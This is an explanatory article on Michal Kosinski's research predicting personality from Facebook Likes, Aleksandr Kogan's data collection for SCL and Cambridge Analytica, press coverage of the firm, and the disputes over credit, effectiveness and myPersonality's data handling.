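# Michal Kosinski and Cambridge Analytica: the Facebook Likes research, the warnings and the dispute over what the firm achieved

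## The research on Facebook Likes and personality

Michal Kosinski is a psychologist at Stanford's business school. As a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, he helped show that a computer can estimate people's personality, and much else about them, from what they "like" on Facebook. His name became tied to a scandal in March 2018, when The Observer reported that a political data firm, Cambridge Analytica, had used Facebook data on tens of millions of people without their consent, possibly to influence the 2016 American presidential election. Cambridge Analytica was set up in 2013, worked for the campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump, and closed in 2018. Its parent was SCL, a British group of companies that sold election services. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, collected the data for SCL in 2014 with his own app, after talks about bringing in Kosinski and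 his colleagues failed. People have argued ever since about whether Kosinski took part, whether his research was the model for the firm's work, and whether that work changed any votes.

### The quiz

Psychologists usually describe personality by scoring people on five scales, known as the Big Five. Openness covers imagination, curiosity and a taste for the new. Conscientiousness is a liking for order and planning, extraversion is a tendency to seek company and stimulation, and agreeableness is a readiness to trust and cooperate. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, anger and mood swings; researchers often reverse this scale and call it emotional stability. The initials spell OCEAN. The scores come from a questionnaire about how people see themselves.

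Kosinski's data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people a personality questionnaire and showed them their scores. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) write in *myPersonality Project website* that David Stillwell launched the app in the summer of 2007, just before starting a doctorate. He planned to share it with 50 friends, but it spread to their friends, and then to friends of those friends. Kosinski joined the project in 2009, and by the time he and Stillwell closed the app in 2012, six million people had taken one of its questionnaires.

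Users could also donate their Facebook data to research by accepting a consent statement and then confirming in a pop-up window from Facebook. About 40 percent did, which would make roughly 2.4 million people, although Morgan (2018), in *Michal Kosinski*, a profile for Times Higher Education, gives four million Facebook profiles. Stillwell and Kosinski say that they never recorded anything about a user's friends, which is one difference from Kogan's later app. The data appealed to researchers because the same person had supplied both a personality score and a list of Likes.

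### From Likes to traits

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) measured how much Likes alone could reveal about 58,466 of these volunteers, all in the United States. Their paper, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Thore Graepel worked at Microsoft Research.

The researchers began with a table in which each row was a user and each column was something users had liked. A cell held a 1 if that user had liked that thing and a 0 if not. The volunteers had liked more than nine million different things, but only one or a few people had liked most of them, so the researchers dropped every Like with fewer than 20 users and every user with fewer than two Likes. That left 55,814 columns and about ten million 1s, which filled only three cells in a thousand.

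Such a wide and mostly empty table is awkward to work with, so the researchers reduced it using singular-value decomposition. This standard technique finds columns that tend to go together and replaces them with a smaller number of components. If people who like anime also tend to like manga and role-playing games, a single component can capture much of that pattern. Each user ended up with 100 component scores in place of 55,814 ones and zeros (30 scores for attributes like sexual orientation, where fewer users had supplied the information). The 100 components kept only 28 percent of the variance in the table, but some of them tracked a trait closely. Adding the third component raised the correlation for openness from 0.1 to 0.4.

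Then came a regression for each trait. For anything on a numerical scale, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a user's component scores and the βs are the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. For attributes with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, they used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of sum into a probability.

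An equation with a hundred weights can fit the quirks of its own training data. To guard against this, the researchers split the volunteers at random into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The published accuracies are therefore for people whose answers were not used to fit the weights. But everyone came from the same pool of volunteers, who were young (25.6 on average), 62 percent female and inclined to take online quizzes.

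The 2013 paper by Kosinski and colleagues cited earlier studies that had predicted personality from personal websites, music collections, and Facebook and Twitter profiles. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, where Kosinski was deputy director, credits the paper in its *Statement on politics* with the first demonstration that digital footprints predict psychological traits. The earlier studies cited in the paper show that this credit is too generous. The paper added a very large sample, a wide range of traits and a kind of data that anyone could look up at the time, since Likes were public by default.

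### What "95 percent accurate" means

For attributes with two values, the researchers reported the AUC ("area under the curve"). An AUC of 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from Caucasian Americans means that, given one person picked at random from each group in the sample, the model ranks the African American as more likely to be African American 95 percent of the time. Guessing scores 0.5. For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation, r, between predicted and measured scores, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

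The two measures are not comparable, though they look alike. Converting a correlation r into the same pairwise terms gives the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher predicted score also has the higher measured score. If scores follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Attribute | Result in the 2013 paper | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | AUC 0.95 | 95% |
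| Male or female | AUC 0.93 | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | AUC 0.88 | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC 0.82 | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | AUC 0.75 | 75% |
| Openness | r = 0.43 | about 64% |
| Extraversion | r = 0.40 | about 63% |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness, emotional stability | r no higher than 0.30 | 60% at most |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 | 60% |

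The conversion slightly understates how well Likes predicted personality, because many random pairs of people differ little in extraversion. Even so, Likes predicted ethnicity, gender and party very well and personality only modestly. For three of the Big Five traits, the model did about as well as it did at predicting whether a person's parents had separated, its weakest result among attributes with two possible values.

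Press accounts mostly reported the high figures and misinterpreted them. The University of Cambridge announced that the models were "95% accurate" at telling African Americans from Caucasian Americans, and BlueSci's *big data in psychology* said the algorithms predicted gender and ethnic origin correctly in over 93 percent of cases. The researchers encouraged this misreading by writing in their abstract that the model discriminates correctly "in 95% of cases" and explaining only later that the figure refers to pairs.

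In real use the model has to label individuals rather than compare one person from each group, so the result depends on where the user sets the cut-off and how common each group is. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to labelling about 88 percent of each group correctly. Labels for rare attributes are much less reliable. Only 4.3 percent of the men in the sample counted as gay, so someone who called every man straight would be right 95.7 percent of the time without identifying a single gay man. With an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off that flags 80 percent of the gay men also flags 20 percent of the straight ones. Among 1,000 men, that means flagging about 34 who are gay and 191 who are not.

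Some of the AUCs may also be too high. The researchers took party, religion and sexual orientation from users' profiles, and they conceded in the paper's supplement that people who declare such things may like different pages from people who don't. This problem does not affect the personality scores, which came from the private questionnaire.

Kosinski and colleagues called a user's Likes "roughly as informative" about openness as the personality test itself, because the predictions' correlation with test scores, 0.43, was close to the 0.50 correlation between two sittings of the test by the same people. But 0.50 is a low standard, because the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits and short tests are less reliable. For the other traits, the predictions' correlation with test scores was about half the correlation between two sittings.

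The Likes that track personality also track politics and demographics. Fans of Hello Kitty, for instance, tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness, but they were also more often Democrats, more often African American and slightly younger than average. The 2013 paper does not test how much Likes add about personality once a person's age, gender and party are known. This gap matters for political uses because campaigns often have that information already.

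### Computers against friends

Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published a second paper in PNAS, whose title stated that computers judge personality more accurately than humans do. Some 86,000 myPersonality users had filled in a 100-item questionnaire about themselves, and for part of this group, Facebook friends had also filled in a 10-item questionnaire about the user. Averaged over the Big Five traits, the computer's judgments from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with users' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. This means that, for two randomly chosen users, the computer would rank them on a trait in the same order as their own answers about 69 percent of the time, and the friends about 66 percent.

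The computer's accuracy rose with the number of Likes. According to Stanford News (2015), it needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user in this study had 227, enough for the computer to do better than everyone except the spouse. Kosinski later told Morgan that an equation with around 200 Likes could outdo "your own wife", which overstates the study's finding. The median user in the 2013 sample had only 68 Likes, so the computer would have judged a typical person there about as accurately as a friend would.

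"More accurate" here means closer to what people said about themselves. This is a reasonable and common measure in psychology, but it favors the computer. The researchers had trained the model on thousands of self-descriptions, so it had learned how people with certain Likes tend to answer this questionnaire. Friends had no such training, and one who rightly saw through someone's flattering self-image would be scored as less accurate. Quartz's *facebook data know you better than your own mother* raised another caveat, that friends filled in only 10 items while the self-ratings used 100. In a check that didn't rely on self-rated personality, the paper found that the computer's judgments also predicted things like substance use and political attitudes better than the friends' did. Still, a lead of 0.07 over a friend with a ten-item form does not show that a computer knows people better than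 their families do.

### The warnings of 2013

Kosinski told Morgan that privacy risk was the "main framing" of the 2013 paper, which is mostly right. Kosinski and colleagues opened with an American retailer that had used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant and send them vouchers, and noted how badly this could end for an unmarried woman in some families. In their conclusion, they warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could make such predictions about large numbers of people without consent and without anyone noticing. A prediction, even a wrong one, "could pose a threat to an individual's well-being, freedom, or even life". Avoiding revealing Likes would not protect users much, because the model relied on weaker and more popular signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page.

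Kosinski repeated the point in the university's announcement, where he asked that users get "transparency and control over their information". The same year he published an op-ed in the Financial Times titled "With Big Data Comes Big Responsibility". According to Morgan, Facebook made Likes private by default within weeks of the paper. Stillwell and Kosinski suggest that their work prompted the change. It may well have, though their evidence is the timing and some follow-up questions from Facebook's science and legal teams.

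The warning was published a year before Kogan's talks with Kosinski. It was about exposure, including the risk that a company or a state might find out someone's political views. It did not mention election campaigns or the manipulation of voters.

Kosinski and colleagues suggested that automated assessment could be harder to cheat than a questionnaire, that products could adapt to their users, and that marketing could improve by "adding psychological dimensions" to its picture of the customer. For example, an insurance advertisement might stress security to neurotic people and potential threats to emotionally stable ones. Fitting advertisements to personality in this way is called psychographic targeting. They gave no experiment or citation to support the suggestion.

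Both papers show that a computer can infer traits from Likes, some of them well and personality moderately. Nobody in either study saw an advertisement, so neither tested whether a message written for a trait influences the people who have it. Kosinski and others examined that question in advertising experiments published in 2017. Knowing the trait also does not settle what the message should be. According to Morgan, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, gave a talk in 2016 that included a gun-rights advertisement for a "neurotic and conscientious audience". The advertisement showed a burglary, whereas the 2013 paper had suggested reassuring neurotic people and using threats with calm ones.

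## Emails, contracts and testimony on Kosinski, Kogan and SCL

Kosinski never worked for SCL, but in early 2014 he and Stillwell discussed a project that Kogan was trying to arrange with it. A few documents from that year are public, and the rest of the evidence is what people recalled later, after they had fallen out. Kogan gave the fullest account, three times in the spring of 2018: in an email to colleagues, published in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*; in a statement to a House of Commons committee, *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018); and in person eight days later, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). By then Facebook had publicly accused him of fraud, so he had good reason to defend himself and to assign some of the responsibility to others.

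### SCL's offer for the myPersonality data

Kogan and Kosinski had collaborated on Facebook research in 2013, though Kogan told the committee he didn't think it ever went anywhere. Kogan's lab also had access to the myPersonality data.

In January or February 2014, a Cambridge doctoral student who also consulted for SCL introduced Kogan to Christopher Wylie. Wylie worked at SCL and later became the best-known whistle-blower on Cambridge Analytica. He wanted advice on surveys, and Kogan hoped that SCL would share commercial datasets with a research institute Kogan wanted to found. When the conversation turned to personality, Kogan introduced Wylie to Stillwell, and SCL asked to buy the whole myPersonality dataset. Kogan wrote that Stillwell considered the request for a few months and then refused, because he had told his users that the data were for academic research.

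Accounts differ on who first suggested predicting personality from Facebook. In a June 2014 letter to the university, which an MP described to Kogan at the hearing, SCL's director of analytics wrote that Kogan had raised the possibility at a meeting in London in January and had introduced the company to Stillwell in Cambridge in February. Kogan remembered SCL as already keen on personality and planning to measure it by telephone, with ten questions per call. He said that the idea of asking survey takers for their Facebook data came from "myself and the two psychometrics members", meaning Stillwell and Kosinski. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, that SCL and its chief, Alexander Nix, had heard of the Psychometrics Centre's research by early 2014 and approached the Cambridge academics because of it.

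SCL's letter is the only one of the three accounts written at the time, but SCL wrote it to defend Kogan in a quarrel with the Centre, and crediting him with the idea may have helped his case. Who gets the credit makes little difference to Kosinski's part, because in every version SCL took up the idea that he and Stillwell had been publishing on.

After Stillwell refused, according to Kogan, the three academics proposed that Kogan form a company and collect new Facebook data. The Centre would then turn the data into personality scores using Apply Magic Sauce, its online tool for predicting traits from Likes, which ran on models Stillwell and Kosinski had already built. If Kogan is right, Stillwell had objected to breaking a promise to his users, not to having SCL as a customer.

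### Why the talks failed

Kosinski's account appears in *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger, 2016), the English version of an article in the Swiss weekly Das Magazin. Kogan approached him on behalf of a company that Kogan would not name, which wanted access to the myPersonality database. Kosinski and his team considered the offer because it would bring the Centre a lot of money, but he hesitated. When Kogan named the company as SCL, Kosinski read on its website that it managed elections and grew uneasy. He then discovered that Kogan had secretly registered a company that was doing business with SCL, and suspected that this company had copied the Likes method. He broke off contact with Kogan and told John Rust, the Centre's director.

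By Kogan's account, the Centre left the project because of a disagreement over money. Wylie had floated a budget of roughly $2 million, and Kogan thought of giving the Centre $500,000 of it for the modelling. SCL then decided to pay only for data collection and could not see why models should cost half a million dollars. Kogan suggested $100,000 as a compromise, the Centre refused, and SCL told him to remove the Centre from the project. He was not quite consistent about the origin of the $500,000 figure. He wrote in his evidence that Stillwell and Kosinski "requested" it, but testified that he had proposed it and they held out for it.

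Rust emailed Kogan in May 2014, accusing him of seeking $1 million while offering the Centre $100,000. When an MP at the hearing asked why Rust had called the plan a "get rich quick" scheme at the Centre's expense, Kogan replied "paranoia" and said Rust's colleagues had missed out "because of greed". The accusation of greed seems unfair. The Guardian understood that Kosinski and Stillwell meant the money for university research, Das Magazin also described it as money for the institute, and Kogan spoke of paying the Centre rather than the two men.

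Rust's figure of $1 million doesn't fit the contract that SCL eventually signed. By Kogan's account, SCL covered the survey costs of about $800,000, paying nearly all of it directly to the survey company Qualtrics, and Kogan's reward was keeping the data. His company, GSR, did not earn its £230,000 until 2015, for a second batch of data. But Kogan and SCL signed the contract after Rust had complained, so it doesn't show what payment Kogan was hoping for in May.

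Both accounts of the break could be broadly true. Kosinski may have wanted $500,000 for the Centre at first and then wanted nothing to do with SCL once he had read about it, while SCL may have decided that the models cost too much. The details are harder to reconcile. If SCL's letter is right, Stillwell met SCL in February, so Kosinski's closest collaborator knew who the client was months before the break. Kogan registered GSR only on 29 May, and Rust's email is from the same month. Either Kosinski discovered GSR and complained to Rust, and Rust wrote to Kogan, all within three days, or the quarrel over money came first. The second seems more likely to me.

 

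| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stillwell met SCL in February 2014 | SCL's letter of June 2014 |
| SCL wanted the myPersonality data | SCL's letter, in part; Kogan's testimony; Kosinski's memory in Grassegger |
| Stillwell refused because of his promise to users | Kogan's memory |
| Kogan offered the Centre $100,000 | Rust's email of May 2014; Kogan's memory |
| SCL removed the Centre over its price | Kogan's memory |
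| Kosinski withdrew because of what SCL did | Kosinski's memory |

The only evidence for Kosinski's motive is therefore his own account, which he gave more than two years later, just after Trump's election had made SCL notorious. He may well be telling the truth, but the passages MPs quoted from the 2014 correspondence were about money and credit. Kogan's account of who dropped whom is no better supported.

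### How GSRApp worked

GSR signed with SCL on 4 June 2014, six days after Kogan registered the company. His partner was Joseph Chancellor, a researcher in his lab. Wylie later gave the contract to the Commons committee, and UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* page lists his papers under 29 March 2018. The contract contradicted Nix, who had told MPs in February 2018 that GSR supplied no data to Cambridge Analytica. In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, Wylie cited it as proof that the firm had hired GSR to harvest millions of Facebook records.

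Kogan reused an app he had made in 2013 for his lab's research. In 2014 he renamed it GSRApp and gave it new terms, supplied by Wylie, that allowed GSR to sell the data. The app's main attraction was its age, because Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would no longer be able to collect data about a user's friends but gave existing apps another year. A rival starting that summer could not have collected the friends' data, even if it had copied the statistics from Kosinski's papers.

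According to the Federal Trade Commission, after a small trial, Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves over the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars each to answer a survey. Besides personality, the surveys covered topics such as political orientation and how often people voted, and SCL added questions on national security for one of its clients. Partway through, the survey asked people to log in to Facebook and let GSRApp collect their data. Half of them refused at first. A promise was then added to the survey that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", but the app took each person's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

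The app collected each survey taker's gender, birth date, location, list of friends and Likes. It also collected the names, genders, birth dates, locations and Likes of those friends, where their privacy settings allowed it. Kogan and Chancellor used the survey takers' answers and Likes to train a model that predicted the answers from the Likes. They then ran the model on the friends, who had not taken the survey and mostly did not know it existed. They generally wanted at least ten Likes before they trusted a score. Finally, they matched the profiles to voter records from SCL and sent back the voters' names and personality scores.

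Everyone in Kosinski's 2013 sample had agreed to donate their data, whereas GSR used its survey takers mainly to collect data about their Facebook friends.

The Federal Trade Commission put the number of survey takers at 250,000 to 270,000 and the number of friends at 50 to 65 million, or roughly 200 friends for each paid survey taker. At least 30 million of the friends were identifiable Americans. The first contract covered 11 states, and a second, in January 2015, added the other 39.

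Kogan and the regulator disagree about how much of the underlying data SCL received. Kogan wrote that SCL never had the full set of Likes, only scores, demographic details and, in 2015, whether people had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL chose. The regulator alleges in its complaint that in April 2015 GSR also handed over the Facebook data it had used to train the model. If that is right, SCL could have built its own personality models without Kogan.

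These are allegations from a complaint, which is how the agency opens a case. In December 2019 the commissioners ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users. The firm was bankrupt and had not answered the complaint, so nobody had challenged the agency's account at a hearing. The ruling concerned deception and privacy promises and did not depend on where the method came from.

### The idea, the models and the data

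The complaint mentions this only in passing, describing the process of training on survey takers and scoring their friends as "inspired by original research by others at the University of Cambridge". The contract is better evidence, because GSR and SCL signed it at the time and for their own purposes. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee quoted the contract's technical schedule in its interim report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2018). The schedule promises models that use Likes to predict personality scores with accuracy "at near test-retest levels", meaning nearly as good as a second sitting of the test. The 2013 paper had found that level of accuracy only for openness.

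The schedule also includes the claim that computer scores had been more accurate than the judgments of friends, family members and romantic partners. Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell made that finding but did not publish it until 2015. Kogan had presumably heard about it from them or their colleagues, and by June 2014 he was using it to describe his own product. He later told MPs that his scores were nearly worthless. Wylie told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that many of the papers behind SCL's methods came from Cambridge.

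The idea passed from Kosinski's group to SCL through Kogan, but this does not establish whether any data or software went with it. Kogan had the opportunity, because his lab could use the myPersonality data. The university described the quarrel as a dispute over intellectual property and obtained formal assurances from Kogan. According to the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, he assured the university that nobody had provided, or would provide, SCL with data, models or software from Stillwell, Kosinski or others at the university. In March 2018 the University of Cambridge (2018) added that Kogan had also given assurances about his own academic data, and that it had so far found no evidence to contradict him.

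All of this rests on the word of Kogan, who was the person under suspicion. His account is believable because he had little need to copy anything. SCL had paid for more than 200,000 new survey takers, several times the sample in the 2013 paper, and that paper explained the method. Kogan told the committee that the Centre was wrong to think models were worth more than data. He said a competent statistician who had the data could learn to build the models in a week. He was talking down a former rival's product, but the techniques in the 2013 paper are standard. No record has surfaced showing that Kosinski's data or models reached GSR or SCL.

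Parts of the Centre's statement are accurate but not very informative. The Centre said that it "never worked with or in any way collaborated with" SCL or GSR, which fits the outcome of the talks but leaves out the talks. It also said that it had not heard of the thisisyourdigitallife app before March 2018. The press often used that name for the app that collected SCL's data, but Kogan gave it to a later version, which only a few hundred people used. Rust knew about the data collection long before 2018. In December 2014 he warned the head of the university's legal department about it, according to Benton's *The Man Who Saw the Dangers of Cambridge Analytics Years Ago*, a digest of a press article. Rust calculated that if 100,000 people used Kogan's app and had 150 friends each, Kogan would have data on 15 million people. He wrote that "their intention is to extend this to the entire US population"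 for use in an election campaign, and he wanted the university to intervene. By then GSR had already finished collecting, and had data on several times as many people as he had estimated.

Kogan applied in 2015 for ethical approval to use GSR's data in his academic research, and the University of Cambridge turned him down. He was applying again when Facebook told him to delete the data.

Two parliamentary reports made Kosinski's involvement less clear. In its interim report, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee called him Kogan's colleague at the Psychometrics Centre, where Kogan never worked. In the final report of February 2019, also titled *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, the MPs mainly criticised Facebook, whose policies they blamed for making the scandal possible. But one heading refers to Facebook data "owned by the Cambridge University Psychometrics Centre" and shared with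 Russia. The text below it cites a deputy information commissioner, who had told MPs that Russian internet addresses were connected to an earlier app at the Centre. That does not show that anyone there shared data, and it has no evident bearing on SCL.

When the committee's chairman asked Kogan how long Kosinski had worked with him at GSR, Kogan replied that Kosinski never had. He said Kosinski "was going to be part of the SCL project", but that it didn't happen. Kogan had just accused the Centre of greed and had no obvious reason to protect Kosinski, so this is probably his most reliable statement about Kosinski.

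## The Das Magazin article and Kosinski's public statements

On 11 December 2015 The Guardian reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. According to Morgan, the newspaper had seen documents showing that SCL first heard from Kogan in early 2014 about modelling personality with social media data. Kosinski writes on his website that he was "behind" The Guardian's report, which he calls the first press report on the firm.

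That is plausible. SCL's letter to the university in June 2014 gave the same account of where the idea came from, so the documents may have originated in the quarrel at Cambridge. Kosinski was central to that quarrel, but so were several other people, and he does not describe what he did for the newspaper. A biography published with his 2025 interview on the podcast Keen On America refers readers to two works for his part in uncovering the firm, Steven Levy's book *Facebook: The Inside Story* and *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, a 2023 book extract by the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden. But van der Linden does not mention a tip to the press. He writes that Kosinski and Stillwell backed out of Kogan's project once they realised that the firm would not fund a grant for academic research, which is closer to Kogan's story about money than to Kosinski's story about elections.

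The dates do not rule out Kosinski's claim. According to Das Magazin, he first heard the name Cambridge Analytica in November 2015, when the Brexit campaign Leave.EU announced that it had hired the firm and people emailed to ask what he had to do with it. That was less than a month before the Guardian report, but it was enough time for someone who already knew about Kogan and SCL and lacked only the subsidiary's name. He also writes on his website that a 2014 play, *Privacy*, depicted his "investigation of Cambridge Analytica", which fits less well because he had apparently not yet heard of the firm. His statement elsewhere on the same page that his research inspired the play is more plausible.

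### The story in Das Magazin

On 3 December 2016, Das Magazin published the article that made Kosinski famous, by Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus, under a German title meaning "I only showed that the bomb exists". Vice's technology site, Motherboard, ran an English version on 28 January 2017 as "The Data That Turned the World Upside Down". Pundits were still debating why Hillary Clinton had lost, and as The New York Review of Books noted, the two journalists "pointed to an entirely different explanation".

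The article begins with Kosinski in a Zurich hotel on the morning after the election, watching Trump's victory on television and suspecting that his research had something to do with it. It then introduces Trump and Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, with the line that one of the three men "enabled the digital revolution", one executed it and one benefited. The first half covers the Facebook research and Kogan's approach to Kosinski. The second half describes how the firm supposedly used personality profiles to win votes.

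Much of the article's second half comes from Nix, who was looking for clients. The journalists drew on a sales talk he gave in New York in September 2016 and on their own interview with him. He told them the firm had profiled the personality of every American adult, 220 million people, and that data had driven "pretty much every message" Trump put out. They report that Trump's team tested 175,000 variations of its advertisements on the day of the third presidential debate.

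Some of the most striking examples have little to do with personality. The 175,000 variations differed mostly in things like headings and colors, and a campaign can test headings and keep the ones people click on without knowing anyone's personality. The campaign showed residents of Miami's Little Haiti news about the Clinton Foundation's failures after the Haitian earthquake, and aimed other videos at African Americans. This is targeting by origin and race, the kind of demographic campaigning Nix had dismissed in his talk as "a really ridiculous idea".

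After the German version appeared, Cambridge Analytica said it had hardly used psychographics and did not use Facebook data, although Nix had told the journalists that it did. The denial was no more reliable than Nix's boast, because GSR had been sending SCL personality scores derived from Facebook data since 2014.

### The clues

Grassegger and Krogerus conceded that the firm would not provide any proof of its effectiveness and that the question might be impossible to answer. They offered some clues, including Cruz's surprising rise in the Republican primaries. But Cruz, who paid the firm at least $5.8 million, dropped out in May 2016 and lost the nomination to Donald Trump, who did not hire the firm until June.

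The journalists also pointed to higher turnout in rural areas and fewer early votes from African Americans. Both changes could have other causes. For instance, Barack Obama, the first Black president, was no longer on the ballot. Crediting the firm would require evidence that turnout changed more among people who saw its advertisements than among similar people who did not, and the article contains no such comparison.

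The article also treated Trump's low spending as a sign that personality-based advertising had made his money go further. But the enormous amount of free news coverage he received could also explain it. His preference for digital advertising over television shows only what his campaign believed would work.

### The critics

Ten days after the German article appeared, *the blame game in a post trump world*, a post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, described it as part of a hunt for culprits that had begun with fake news. Dave Karpf, who studies online politics at George Washington University, called the firm "the Theranos of political data", after the blood-testing company whose technology did not work. He did not dispute the science of sorting people by personality, but said nobody had shown that the firm could overcome the practical difficulties of applying it to voters.

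People who had worked with the firm told BuzzFeed much the same. A former campaign staffer recalled that the firm became "very hesitant" whenever the campaign wanted to test its psychographics. The View from Cullingworth's *More on how Big Data didn't win it* (2017) reproduces the passage.

Public Seminar (2017) partly defended the article. It accepted that the evidence for the firm's effectiveness was poor and that some of the criticism was fair, but objected that BuzzFeed had relied on anonymous sources and that critics had then dismissed the danger entirely. It cited a 2010 Facebook experiment in which people who saw that their friends had voted were 0.39 percent more likely to vote, for a total of about 340,000 extra voters. The experiment is a good reason to worry about Facebook, but it provides little evidence about psychographic targeting because it relied on social pressure from friends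 and did not tailor messages to users' personalities.

In a later comment quoted by Public Seminar, Grassegger called the firm "a completely opportunist actor" whose main interest was not even the election. The quoted comment does not address whether the firm's methods worked.

Richterich (2018), in *How Data-driven Research Fuelled the Cambridge Analytica Controversy*, blames Kosinski as well as the journalists. In her view, linking the firm's sales pitch to respected research made the pitch more believable, and researchers who vouched for their methods in such articles helped the firm even while disowning it. She has a point, because the article's only experimental evidence was a set of early results from Kosinski's own advertising experiments, which came from product marketing. The journalists call these results "alarming" near the end, and a reader could easily take them as confirmation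 of what Nix had said about voters.

### Bombs, viruses and fire

The article closes with Kosinski denying that any of this was his fault: "I did not build the bomb. I only showed that it exists." He argues that the danger already existed, because Facebook was collecting the data, the statistics were standard, and anyone could have combined the two. On this view, publishing the result told the public about a risk without creating one.

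Kosinski's bomb comparison partly counts against him, because knowing that bombs work is useful to someone deciding whether to build one. The 2013 paper also described the steps of the method and reported how accurate it was, which went beyond showing that it existed.

In his interview with Morgan, which Times Higher Education published on 22 March 2018, Kosinski compared his warnings to warnings about a virus. Telling people that flu is deadly "doesn't make it deadly", he said. He admitted that such a warning might also be "giving some bad guys some bad ideas", but thought that most of them already had the idea. The interview appeared days after the Observer's revelations. However, Morgan describes talking to him on the day Kosinski published his advertising experiments, in November 2017, so Kosinski may have made some of these remarks before the scandal broke.

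Kosinski called Cambridge Analytica's staff "novices who didn't know what they were doing" and said their openness about their methods was one sign of this. He said the people working for Obama and Clinton were several levels better at targeting and knew to keep quiet. He thought the firm's critics "worry about the wrong thing", because governments and more serious companies could do far more damage. He was even glad of the firm's boasting, because he had been warning about privacy for years and people had only wanted to hear why liking curly fries predicted intelligence.

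Three weeks later, on 12 April, Stanford's business school published *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica* (Andrews, 2018), in which Kosinski said that psychological targeting was effective "as a tool of digital mass persuasion". He compared it to fire, which can heat a house or burn it down, and said that because nobody can ban fire, people need firefighters and safety equipment.

Kosinski could consistently believe both that targeting works and that this firm was a minor danger, because a technique can work even if a particular company isn't skilled at using it. He had run experiments on targeting, but he offered Morgan only his opinion about the firm. His comparison with the Democrats is especially weakly supported, because Grassegger and Krogerus reported no evidence that the Democrats had used psychometric profiling.

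He also described the technique itself differently on different occasions. In April he said it was much easier to think of manipulative uses than good ones. In July he told The Guardian that psychological targeting in politics was "overall" a great technology and "great for democracy", because messages that fit people's interests and personality make them more engaged. When the interviewer objected that a campaign could use the same methods to keep its opponent's voters at home, he replied that every American politician was already doing this.

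### Does publishing help the wrong people?

The main objection to Kosinski's work is that publishing a way to do something dangerous helps anyone who wants to do it. A mathematician raised this objection on Twitter after Kosinski reported in a later paper that software could guess sexual orientation from photographs, telling him, "What you call academic research, I call weaponised algorithms."

Kosinski answers that companies and governments already had these methods, so secrecy would only have kept the public ignorant. He has good evidence that Facebook had them before the 2013 paper. In emails from 2011 that he showed to The Guardian, Facebook employees told him that they were inferring personality from users' language. The company filed a patent on the idea in 2012, and van der Linden quotes a passage from it saying that the inferred traits "may be used for targeting".

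Kosinski's answer fails for SCL. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the Cambridge research led SCL to the academics, and Kogan's contract repeated the research's claims. Facebook had developed something similar, but that didn't help SCL because Facebook wasn't offering to share it. Calling the firm's staff novices weakens Kosinski's answer further, because novices need a published method more than experts do.

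It is harder to say how much the paper helped SCL. The firm might have found the idea in earlier studies, and it depended on Kogan's old app for the data, which it could not have got from any journal.

Kosinski and Stillwell believe that publication prompted Facebook to make Likes private by default. If so, publication also did some good, but the change did not stop GSRApp from collecting the Likes of users' friends.

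### The dispute over myPersonality's data

In 2018 Kosinski and Stillwell also had to defend their handling of their own data. Facebook suspended the myPersonality app in April. In May, New Scientist reported that a working username and password for the dataset had been on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, for about four years, and that anyone who found them could have downloaded the data. Facebook banned the app in August, saying that the researchers had refused an audit and had shared data with academics and companies under weak protections. The ban had little practical effect because they had closed the app in 2012.

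Stillwell and Kosinski reply on the project's website that a professor at an American university had put the login in a file meant for students. They closed that account when they learned of it in April, and they say nothing similar had happened in nine years of sharing. They also say Facebook never told them they had broken its rules, and that they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's reference to companies. The website carries a note from May 2018, so they may have written their reply before the ban.

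The website describes the shared data as anonymised, but Kosinski told The Guardian that much of the Facebook data was "de-anonymisable". He also said nobody could guarantee that the researchers who received it would keep their promise not to use it commercially. About 280 researchers had used the data, including Kogan. Stillwell and Kosinski say Kogan assured the university in 2014 that he had deleted his copy.

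They stopped sharing the data in April 2018. The reason given on the website is the burden of vetting projects and complying with regulations, but Kosinski complained to The Guardian that "Twitter warriors and sensation-seeking writers" had made Stillwell shut the project down. He also said he had once suggested to Faception, an Israeli company that claims to read character from faces, that it talk to Stillwell about buying the data. He said Stillwell declined. The two men say they also turned down Kogan's offer in 2014.

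### Living without privacy

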